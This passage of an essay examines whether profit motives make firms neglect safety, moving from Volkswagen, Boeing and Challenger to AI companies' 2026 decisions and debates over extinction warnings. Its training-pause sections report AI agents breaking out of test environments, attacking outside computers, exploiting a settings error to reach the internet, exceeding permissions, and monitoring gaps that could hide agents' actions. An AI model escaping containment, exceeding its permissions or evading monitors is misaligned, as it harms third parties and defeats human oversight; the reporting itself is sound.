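The think tank AEI reports that nitrogen oxide emissions from the smaller engines were up to 40 times the legal limit. When regulators asked why emissions differed between the laboratory and the road, Volkswagen at first blamed an ordinary software problem and offered a voluntary recall. It admitted the cheating in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

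Volkswagen's chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned, and by 2020 the emissions scandal had cost the company more than €30 billion. That was far more than it could have saved by cheating, but the managers did not expect to pay it. If they had put the chance of discovery at 1%, the expected cost would have been €300 million, or about €27 per car, which is probably less than better pollution controls would have cost.

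Competition may have contributed to Volkswagen's emissions cheating. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that combined cars' actual emissions with measures of how many similar cars a buyer could choose instead. The researchers' models linked fiercer competition to more cheating. But private greed isn't the whole explanation, since the German state of Lower Saxony held a fifth of the votes in Volkswagen.

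### How Boeing kept pilots from needing new training

In 2011 Boeing was considering an entirely new airliner to replace the 737. Its European rival Airbus was already selling a version of the A320 that used much less fuel. When American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, prepared to order hundreds, Boeing decided it could respond faster by putting new engines on the 737, and it called the result the 737 MAX.

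The larger engines sat further forward and tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose back down. In its final form, MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor, even though the plane had two.

Airlines save money if their pilots can fly a new model without practising in a simulator. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX turned out to require it. An investigation by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives, published in 2020, described what followed:

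- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing went on assuming that pilots would react within four seconds.
- In 2013 employees discussed not presenting MCAS as a new function, because regulators might then demand more tests and training.
- In 2016 Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had made it able to operate at low speed, for instance soon after take-off.

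In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air plane repeatedly until it crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that there could be about fifteen more such crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem, but it let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in the same way, killing another 157.

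Regulators grounded the MAX, and in the United States the grounding lasted twenty months. In January 2020 Boeing put the cost at more than $18 billion. A year later it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA. Most of this was compensation for airlines, and the fine was only $244 million. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job but left with about $62 million in pay and pension benefits.

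Southwest's first order was for 150 aircraft, so the discount put $150 million at stake, less than 1% of what the crashes cost. If Boeing cared only about money, then on that contract alone it should have paid for the training if it thought the chance of such a disaster was above about one in 120. The real threshold was higher, because requiring extra training would also have made the MAX harder to sell to other airlines. But it seems unlikely that anyone at Boeing knowingly accepted a large chance of two crashes. They probably persuaded themselves that the danger was much smaller than it was, and the pressure to match Airbus made this easier to believe.

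Neither company's history shows how a firm without shareholders would have behaved. In January 1986 NASA, a government agency that doesn't seek profit, launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather after engineers at one of its contractors had warned against it. All seven people on board died. The contractor had money at stake, but NASA's managers had a schedule to keep and pushed back against the warning.

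### Why the results point both ways

A firm that cares only about money will take a precaution if

cost of the precaution < p × d × L

Here p is how much the precaution reduces the chance of harm, d is the chance that the harm is traced to the firm, and L is what the firm loses if that happens. At a nuclear plant, everyone notices a shutdown and the owner loses revenue at once, so d and L are high. Volkswagen's managers thought d was low. At Boeing, d was close to 1 because a crash brings an investigation, but the managers seem to have underestimated p.

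This suggests that profit-seeking might make a firm careful if buyers see the danger and go elsewhere, or if the firm itself has to bear the cost of failure. The table compares each case with these two conditions.

| Case | Can the buyer see the danger? | Does the firm bear the cost of failure? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | No | Yes for shutdowns, only partly for a disaster | Everyday safety no worse, perhaps better |
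| Pollution tests in New York and Chile | Often, but it mostly harms other people | Rarely | More lenient when rivals arrived |
| Safety checks in Chile | Often, and it threatens the driver too | Rarely | More lenient, but no clear rise in accidents |
| Nursing homes | Poorly | Apparently little | More deaths after private equity buyouts |
| 45 experiments | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | Slightly worse behaviour on average |
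| Volkswagen | No | Heavily, but only once caught | Years of cheating |
| Boeing | No | Heavily, but only after the crashes | 346 deaths |

A buyer's ability to see a danger helps only if the buyer cares about it. A driver who knows that his car pollutes may look for a garage that will pass it anyway. He has more reason to worry about bad brakes, which may be why Barahona and colleagues found no effect on accidents even though companies passed more unsafe cars. Drivers could have noticed the faults later and repaired them, or driven more carefully until they did.

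Nursing home patients do mind poor care, but they often can't tell it from good care, and research that Gupta and colleagues cite finds that official quality ratings have little influence on which home people choose. The government also provides about 75% of the average home's revenue. Care declined most in homes that got an above-average share of their money from Medicare, as we would expect if a home can provide worse care without losing income.

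Whether a firm bears the cost of failure explains the results better. Customers could not tell whether their electricity came from a safe reactor, but the owners took care because shutdowns were expensive. In New York, the state revoked or suspended the licences of only 175 testing stations in 2010, about 1.5% of those in the study, so a lenient garage was unlikely to be punished. But Boeing was careless and ended up bearing an enormous cost. For the cost to make a firm careful, the firm has to expect it, and the people making the decision have to believe the warning.

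The two conditions came partly from these same cases, so the table can't prove them right. The experiments don't test the conditions, because each team set up the harm differently.

### A failure that happens only once

None of these studies measured the risk of extinction, so their findings may not apply to a technology whose worst failure would happen once and affect everyone.

Buyers would probably do little to restrain a technology that posed an existential risk, because they could see its everyday faults but could not observe its worst failure before it happened. Even a buyer who understood the danger would have little reason to give the technology up, since, like the driver of a polluting car, they would get the benefit while most of the harm fell on others.

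A firm that caused an existential catastrophe would bear only its owners' share of the cost, like Alphabet in Venkatesh's example. Unlike Boeing, it also could not learn from its first disaster, so managers who underestimated the danger could discover their mistake only through smaller accidents.

Hausman points out that the same maintenance often prevents both shutdowns and more serious accidents at nuclear plants, so an owner who only wants to keep the reactor running may also make a meltdown less likely. Similarly, an AI company has a reason to fix a system that ignores its instructions, because customers will complain, and the fix might also reduce the chance of losing control of a more powerful system. Firms would have much less financial reason to take a precaution that protects against the worst failure but doesn't affect how well the product works from day to day. A nuclear regulator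 can make neglecting even that kind of precaution expensive by ordering the owner to shut the reactor down.

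## What AI companies did when safety cost them money

In 2026 no American regulator had clear power to make an AI company stop training a dangerous system, the way a nuclear regulator can order a reactor to be shut down. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California did not propose emergency shutdowns until November. The companies therefore decided for themselves how much revenue to give up for safety. Their decisions bear more directly on existential risk than those of cigarette companies or nursing homes. But there are few such decisions, and outsiders often have only the company's own account of why it acted.

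### How OpenAI moved from charity to company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders, who included Altman and Elon Musk, said they wanted AI to benefit everyone and did not want to have to earn a return for investors. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for enough computers. They set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that.

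OpenAI capped its investors' returns at 100 times their investment to weaken the profit incentive, because investors who reached the cap could gain nothing more from a more powerful system. But very few investments return that much, so in practice OpenAI's investors had much the same incentive as any others.

OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive without asking the investors, and on 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

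The crisis at OpenAI is better evidence of the limits of the directors' power than of a victory of profit over safety, which is how people often describe it. The directors had no duty to make money for anyone, yet they could not enforce their dismissal of Altman once the staff and the largest investor opposed it. The employees did have money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. But a law firm that investigated the dismissal concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted because of product safety or the pace of development.

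In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the shareholders' financial interests. It also removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint the directors. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

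Musk, who owned a rival AI company, sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing its leaders of turning a charity he had funded into a source of private wealth. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The verdict removed an obstacle to OpenAI's share offering but did not settle whether OpenAI had abandoned its original purpose.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

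Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they did not think it was on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The company they started in 2021 is also a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes two further limits on shareholders' power. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects and removes a majority of the directors. On most other matters, a company belonging to the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes.

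The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concludes that public shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI blogger Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can also overrule Anthropic's trust. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, but not one concerned with AI safety in particular.

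In Venkatesh's hypothetical, Alphabet fires a chief executive who won't release a dangerous technology. Anthropic's investors could not fire its chief executive for that against the founders' wishes. So if Anthropic puts revenue ahead of safety, shareholder votes are probably not the reason.

Anthropic's need for money could give it a motive to build the best model. Mowshowitz calculates that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised before the share sale, but that it had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models* puts Anthropic's spending commitments at more than $500 billion. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. Even if the lower figure is right, Anthropic can keep its promises only if its sales grow enormously or investors keep funding it, and both are more likely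 if it has the best model.

The share sale brought in $93.5 billion, more than the $81.3 billion that newspapers first reported. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks had used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia added about $26 billion. The founders sold 23.6 million of their own shares for almost $2 billion, so they have a personal profit incentive as well as control.

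### Eight decisions

The three usual explanations of AI companies' behavior predict different decisions about when to hold back a system. A company that cares only about profit will do so if it expects an accident to cost more than the delay. A company that fears its rivals will do so only if they do the same, or if it is far enough ahead to keep its lead despite the delay. A company whose leaders believe they have a mission to make AI safe should sometimes hold back alone and accept the loss.

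Belief in a mission can lead a company to be cautious, but it can also lead it to hurry. The magazine Down To Earth describes how AI companies reason that someone will build the technology anyway, so the responsible company had better build it first. A company's decision is good evidence of that belief only if neither profit nor fear of a rival would have led to the same choice.

| Company and date (2026) | What it gave up or kept | Commercial cost | Stated reason | Did rivals follow? |
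|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Dropped its pledge to pause and kept the freedom to go on training | None | Stopping alone would not help while rivals carried on | OpenAI had already given itself similar freedom in 2025 |
| Anthropic, February | Refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons | A contract worth up to $200 million, and other government business | The models were not reliable enough for such weapons, and such surveillance was wrong | OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon, with limits of its own |
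| OpenAI, August | Paused some training for two weeks | Later products, amount unpublished | Stronger controls after its agents escaped | Anthropic also paused some work, after incidents of its own |
| Anthropic, August | Paused its riskier training for several weeks | Later products, amount unpublished | Better security after its agents broke into outside systems | OpenAI had already paused |
| OpenAI, September | Put off its share offering until 2027 | Later access to public investors' money | Safety work | No, Anthropic went ahead |
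| Meta, September | Delayed a model in its Muse series | Later sales, amount unpublished | Safety and security concerns | No general delay |
| OpenAI, September | Paused training of its most capable models for 11 days | Later products, amount unpublished | Closing gaps after a model reached the internet | No matching pause known |
| OpenAI, September | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Several weeks of sales | The model did not reliably stay within its permissions | No, Google announced a new flagship model two days after the news |

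### The promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will use as its models become more capable. In it, the company promised to stop training more powerful systems if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to promise to stop on its own when competitors were advancing quickly.

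This is almost exactly how a leader behaves in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, where the size of a company's lead limits how careful it can be. Since WGCU describes Anthropic and OpenAI as neck and neck, the new policy would probably require neither a pause nor much delay in a year like 2026.

Fear of rivals is the stated reason and explains the change well, but the other two motives could also have led to it. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion, which would have been much harder if it had stopped training new models. Someone who thought Anthropic was more careful than its competitors could also approve the change on safety grounds, because a pause would leave the less careful companies in the lead.

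Profit and mission would conflict if Anthropic had a large lead, because a pause would still cost it money but would not let a careless rival win. The new policy leaves a pause possible in that case, which is slight evidence that the mission still influences the company's decisions, though nobody has yet seen Anthropic in that position.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which came to a head in the same week, is stronger evidence of a mission. The contract was worth about 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year, but the government also told its agencies to stop using the company's products and declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. That threatened its business with any company that worked for the armed forces. Fear of rivals should have made Anthropic give in, and OpenAI agreed terms with the Pentagon within hours. The publicity brought Anthropic some customers,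 but that seems unlikely to have been its motive. However, the dispute was about how a government might use AI, not how fast to build it.

### The training pauses

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that AI agents they were testing had attacked other organisations' computers. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed environment, while Anthropic and a testing partner had accidentally left theirs connected to the internet, according to the Hindustan Times. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources into safety. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic said that it had stopped some outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

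In September another OpenAI model used a mistake in the company's settings to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October.

OpenAI hasn't said how much a pause like that costs, but Anthropic's figures give an idea of the scale. Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). If an 11-day pause delayed that growth by 11 days, sales would then run about $3.5 billion a year lower than otherwise, for as long as the growth lasted. The true cost would be smaller, because much of the growth comes from existing models, which the company can keep selling during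 a pause.

A company can have financial reasons to stop its agents from attacking other people's computers, even if it doesn't care about humanity. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Any of those organisations might sue or take their business elsewhere, and business customers are unlikely to want an agent that might attack their computers. So profit alone could explain the pauses, much as it explains why nuclear plant owners try to avoid shutdowns.

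Fear of rivals explains the companies' decisions less well, at least in September, when OpenAI seems to have stopped alone. But 11 days is too short to lose a lead that took years to build, so the pause shows only that OpenAI would accept a small disadvantage. It is unclear what OpenAI would do if safety required a six-month pause.

Before it resumed training after the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and it repaired the flaws they found. Nobody had known about these flaws, some of which let the agents reach the internet. OpenAI said it found no easy route out that the agents could also have hidden from its monitoring. Three weeks later, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring. OpenAI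 told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times.

A company that put safety first might have waited for that confirmation, or it might have trusted its own tests, which were evidently hard to pass. A larger worry is that OpenAI and Anthropic announced all these pauses after their agents had reached outside systems, because pausing after an incident protects people only if they survive the first serious one.

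### Delayed products and share sales

In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. OpenAI kept selling its existing models, and Mowshowitz's *AI #196* mentions that it had released a newer one, Astra 6.2, by late November. OpenAI therefore lost some weeks of sales from one product. A business that buys an agent wants it to stay within its permissions, so OpenAI had both a commercial and a safety reason to wait.

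Meta's delay is harder to judge. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned it in September while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. The delay supported his argument that companies could be careful without an agreement. Meta cited safety and security, but software companies often delay products to fix security problems, whether or not they worry about existential risk.

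OpenAI's decision about its share offering looks at first like a larger sacrifice. Altman said that neither egos nor "incentives for profit" should get in the way of reducing the danger, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026* (2026). But OpenAI had been leaning towards 2027 for months:

- In June, when it filed its first papers, it said an offering might be a while away because some things were probably easier to do as a private company.
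- The New York Times reported the same month that OpenAI was considering a delay until 2027. Business Today's *2026 public debut* (2026) notes that shares in Musk's company SpaceX had just fallen sharply.
- In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, though it might move sooner. She said the $122 billion it had raised in March gave it flexibility, as Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) reports.

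Safety may have been the deciding factor, but it probably changed the date by a few months at most. The delay also cost OpenAI little, at a time when it had plenty of money.

Anthropic went ahead with its share sale in November, and its owners now see every day what investors think of its decisions. Martin notes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that AI stocks fell in the week after the heads of the leading companies called for slower progress. He thinks this reaction gives even executives who sincerely want to slow down a strong incentive not to. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that the companies are under pressure to keep offering better models to justify their valuations. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*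 that Anthropic is asking investors to pay for a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that the technology could outpace safety.

Anthropic's founders have enough votes to ignore a falling share price. But if the price fell, the company would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount, and its employees' shares would be worth less.

### What insiders said

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that special forms of corporate governance would not be enough to change this. They asked the companies to let employees criticise them, to set up an anonymous way to report dangers, and not to punish anyone who went public after other methods had failed.

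One of the thirteen was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that year over safety. He had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take them. Mills reports that he has since given talks to people still working on AI. He describes them as continually asking each other whether they should stop and whether they are "the good guys".

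By July 2026, hundreds of AI employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for a slowdown in AI development. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that the company was acting irresponsibly. He left before his shares had vested, according to NDTV, so he gave them up. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his shares "in a heartbeat" to raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, the Hindustan Times reported.

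These people knew the companies from the inside, and a few of them suffered for speaking out, so they probably meant what they said. Whether the executives' warnings are equally sincere is a separate dispute. But they are not a random sample of employees, because those who worry most are the most likely to sign a letter or leave, while those who stay hold shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. They also disagree about why the companies continue. The 2024 letter blames financial incentives, whereas Down To Earth suggests that the race is perhaps the most important reason.

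Resignations over safety could make a company less careful. Down To Earth predicts that employers will replace anyone who quits, and the replacement may worry less about safety.

### Amodei's essay and what followed

On 12 September, a few days after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive joined the calls for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make the dangers of AI worse. He had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to help build its own successors and because the summer's incidents had shown what badly behaved agents could do. He thought more powerful agents might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months.

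An Anthropic co-founder wanted AI companies to take more time over safety without stopping training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as hoping for "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability.

Anthropic took one of Amodei's proposed steps on its own, promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company with almost the same access as employees. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. But evaluators don't slow a company down much. The steps that would slow companies down depend on agreement among companies or governments, and Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will not slow down alone. He also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to improve AI, which was one of the two developments that alarmed Amodei. Musk agreed with the essay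 too, but he expected research to continue at the same speed while companies held back public releases, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Fear of rivals fits this pattern best, because each company took the cheap steps alone and made the expensive ones conditional on the others taking them too. Martin thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. But the pursuit of profit could produce the same pattern. Alberto points out in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies dominate the most advanced AI and that others will find it hard to catch up. If the two slowed down together, neither would lose customers to the other, and both might save money on computers. A better test of their motives would be whether they still supported a slowdown that let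 a third company catch up.

In a second essay, published in November and quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also tries to get rivals to follow. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff can make companies safer even when competition for customers doesn't.

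Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes had no real choice. He also objects that joining the race encourages others to race, and that a company in second place could set an equally good example. This is a serious problem for the claim that Anthropic competes because of its mission. If Anthropic could influence its rivals without leading, its mission does not require it to keep up with them, and its reasons for doing so are more likely to be commercial.

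Development had not visibly slowed by the time of the share sale. That week, Hashim and colleagues described a report suggesting that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's work, and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

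On 3 December OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the other companies that signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House agreed on their first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company will hire an outside auditor by the end of December and aim to have a committee of independent directors review its compliance by 31 January 2027. None of the deadlines the White House announced requires a company to train its models more slowly.

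## Whether warnings of extinction are made for profit

Several of the companies that agreed in December to hire auditors had spent the autumn warning that AI might kill everyone. They also had to please investors. People who blame profit for existential risk think it leads companies to take too many chances, while critics of the warnings often conclude that it leads companies to exaggerate or invent the danger.

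### Three accusations

Some critics regard the warnings as advertising, because saying that AI could end humanity implies that it is capable enough to be useful to businesses. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* argues that hype about AI's power "stokes the kind of awe that gets funding". The warnings may also attract job applicants. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, says in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) that doom scenarios tempt the companies because "it helps them recruit certain types of folks".

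Warning of extinction would be a strange way to win customers. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, imagines a door-to-door salesman selling a microwave oven that has a 2% to 25% chance of destroying the human race. But warnings that frighten customers may attract investors and recruits. The evidence about investors is mixed. AI stocks fell after the companies' leaders called for slower progress, but Anthropic's share sale two months later set a record.

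Others think the warnings distract people from harm AI is already doing. "Once again we're talking about existential risk," says Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). She complains that this pushes aside present dangers, such as military AI that people already use to kill. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in 2025, in online experiments with about 10,800 people. Reading about catastrophic risks from AI made people more worried about those risks, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments didn't cover legislators or newspaper editors, who have limited time and space and may have to choose between the two kinds of risk.

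The remaining accusation is that the companies want rules that would shut out smaller rivals. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, wrote that if the companies insisted on their own framework, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column that quotes him, points out that an audit costs a small company about as much as a large one. A $5 million audit, for example, would take half the revenue of a start-up with $10 million in sales, but less than 0.01% of Anthropic's. The column also notes that Amodei asked for audits in his September essay but did not mention product liability, under which a company would pay more if its products did more harm.

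This is the most plausible of the three accusations, because a company could gain from such rules whether or not the danger was real. But the column names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose, and Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, so it could easily afford an audit. Rules could still hurt Meta if they restricted the models it gives away, since nobody can recall a model after other people have copied it.

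Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist who has invested in Anthropic, also warns that the rules the company supports could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). His criticism is more credible than most because an oligopoly would raise the value of his Anthropic shares, although he may also own start-ups that the rules would burden.

### What researchers outside the companies think

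Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all three stories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

He relies mainly on a survey by AI Impacts for the outside experts. AI Impacts is a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In December 2024 it wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that about 10% replied and that 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026.

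Researchers in the survey estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median had been 5% a year earlier, but opinion probably changed less than this suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median could easily have stayed at 5% if slightly fewer than half had said 10% or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents in the 2023 survey had already said at least 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

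Worried people may be more likely to answer such a survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of around 50% to a similar question at a public Harvard event about existential risk from AI. AI Impacts replies in the *FAQ* on its methods that its invitations don't mention risk. It also checked the 2023 answers of people who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was 5%, the same as everyone else's. So the most worried researchers did not produce that figure, though people who have hardly thought about a question may not answer it reliably.

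Researchers look much less worried in a different survey. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024 and asked what one thing most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. Another 4% of answers concerned keeping AI under control, while misuse and misinformation were more common answers. Overall, 87% thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks.

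The surveys disagree partly because they asked different questions. A person can think extinction has a 5% chance and worry more about losing their job, which seems more likely and sooner. But it would be odd to believe firmly in a 10% chance that everyone dies and not worry about that most. Many researchers who give such numbers may not be very confident in them. O'Donovan and colleagues also object that asking for a probability assumes researchers can forecast something nobody has seen. Both surveys had low response rates. AI Impacts puts the rate for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey at 4%, while they report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started it.

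Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" goes slightly beyond what the survey shows, because few of its respondents came from the leading companies. In 2023, researchers in industry and researchers in universities each gave a median of at least 5%. The companies' leaders disagree. Amodei's estimates have ranged from 10% to 25%, while Altman once put the chance of extinction at about 2%, Smith reports. Altman's figure is a fifth of the median in the 2024 survey, which is hard to explain if he was exaggerating the danger to sell his product.

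The survey shows that many people with no AI company to promote take the danger seriously. Alexander adds the examples of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton is less independent than Bengio because he worked for Google until 2023, but he left so that he could speak freely. The third winner, Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried.

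### What the founders said before they had companies

In October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in a debate with Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety, and that he hoped to get developers to cooperate.

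That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Hedley suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, kept asking how this would help to raise money and win. The idea of slowing down together, which Sacks calls a cartel, is therefore at least nine years old. OpenAI had little to sell then, and at least one of its leaders thought the idea would make it harder to make money.

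Altman's 2015 warning that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence is weaker evidence, because he co-founded OpenAI that December. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders* that he left this threat out when he testified to Congress in 2023. He talked instead about privacy, children's safety, disinformation and jobs. Someone trying to distract Congress from present harms would be unlikely to list them.

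None of this proves that the leaders' recent warnings are disinterested, because a company can choose when to publicise a belief its founder has held for years. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* observes that most of the people who give these warnings go on building AI, and argues that they want the public to accept it as inevitable. Smith suggests they could be sincere and still carry on, either because they expect someone else to build it if they don't, or because they hope AI will make them immortal if it doesn't kill them. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* accuses the industry of something closer to self-deception, because it seems to have come to believe its own myth about the power of what it makes.

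Warning of extinction for profit would also be risky. A company that tells politicians its product might kill everyone may get a ban instead of rules that suit it, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026. Mowshowitz adds in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, mainly through social pressure, which makes little sense if such talk is good marketing. A company might want only its executives to deliver the message, but then it would still be treating the message as dangerous when other employees deliver it.

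### When a warning is evidence of danger

Yudkowsky and Soares think executives' motives are beside the point. "If discussing danger is profitable, that doesn't affect whether the danger is real," they write. They would rather people asked whether anyone can make an AI that stays friendly after it becomes more intelligent than humans. They are right, but most people can't judge the technical arguments for themselves and have to decide whom to believe.

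A warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker would have been less likely to give it had there been no danger. In terms of odds:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real) / (chance of the warning if it isn't)

Suppose, with invented figures, that you start with a 10% chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that 60% of people who work on AI come to fear the danger if it is real, and 20% do if it isn't.

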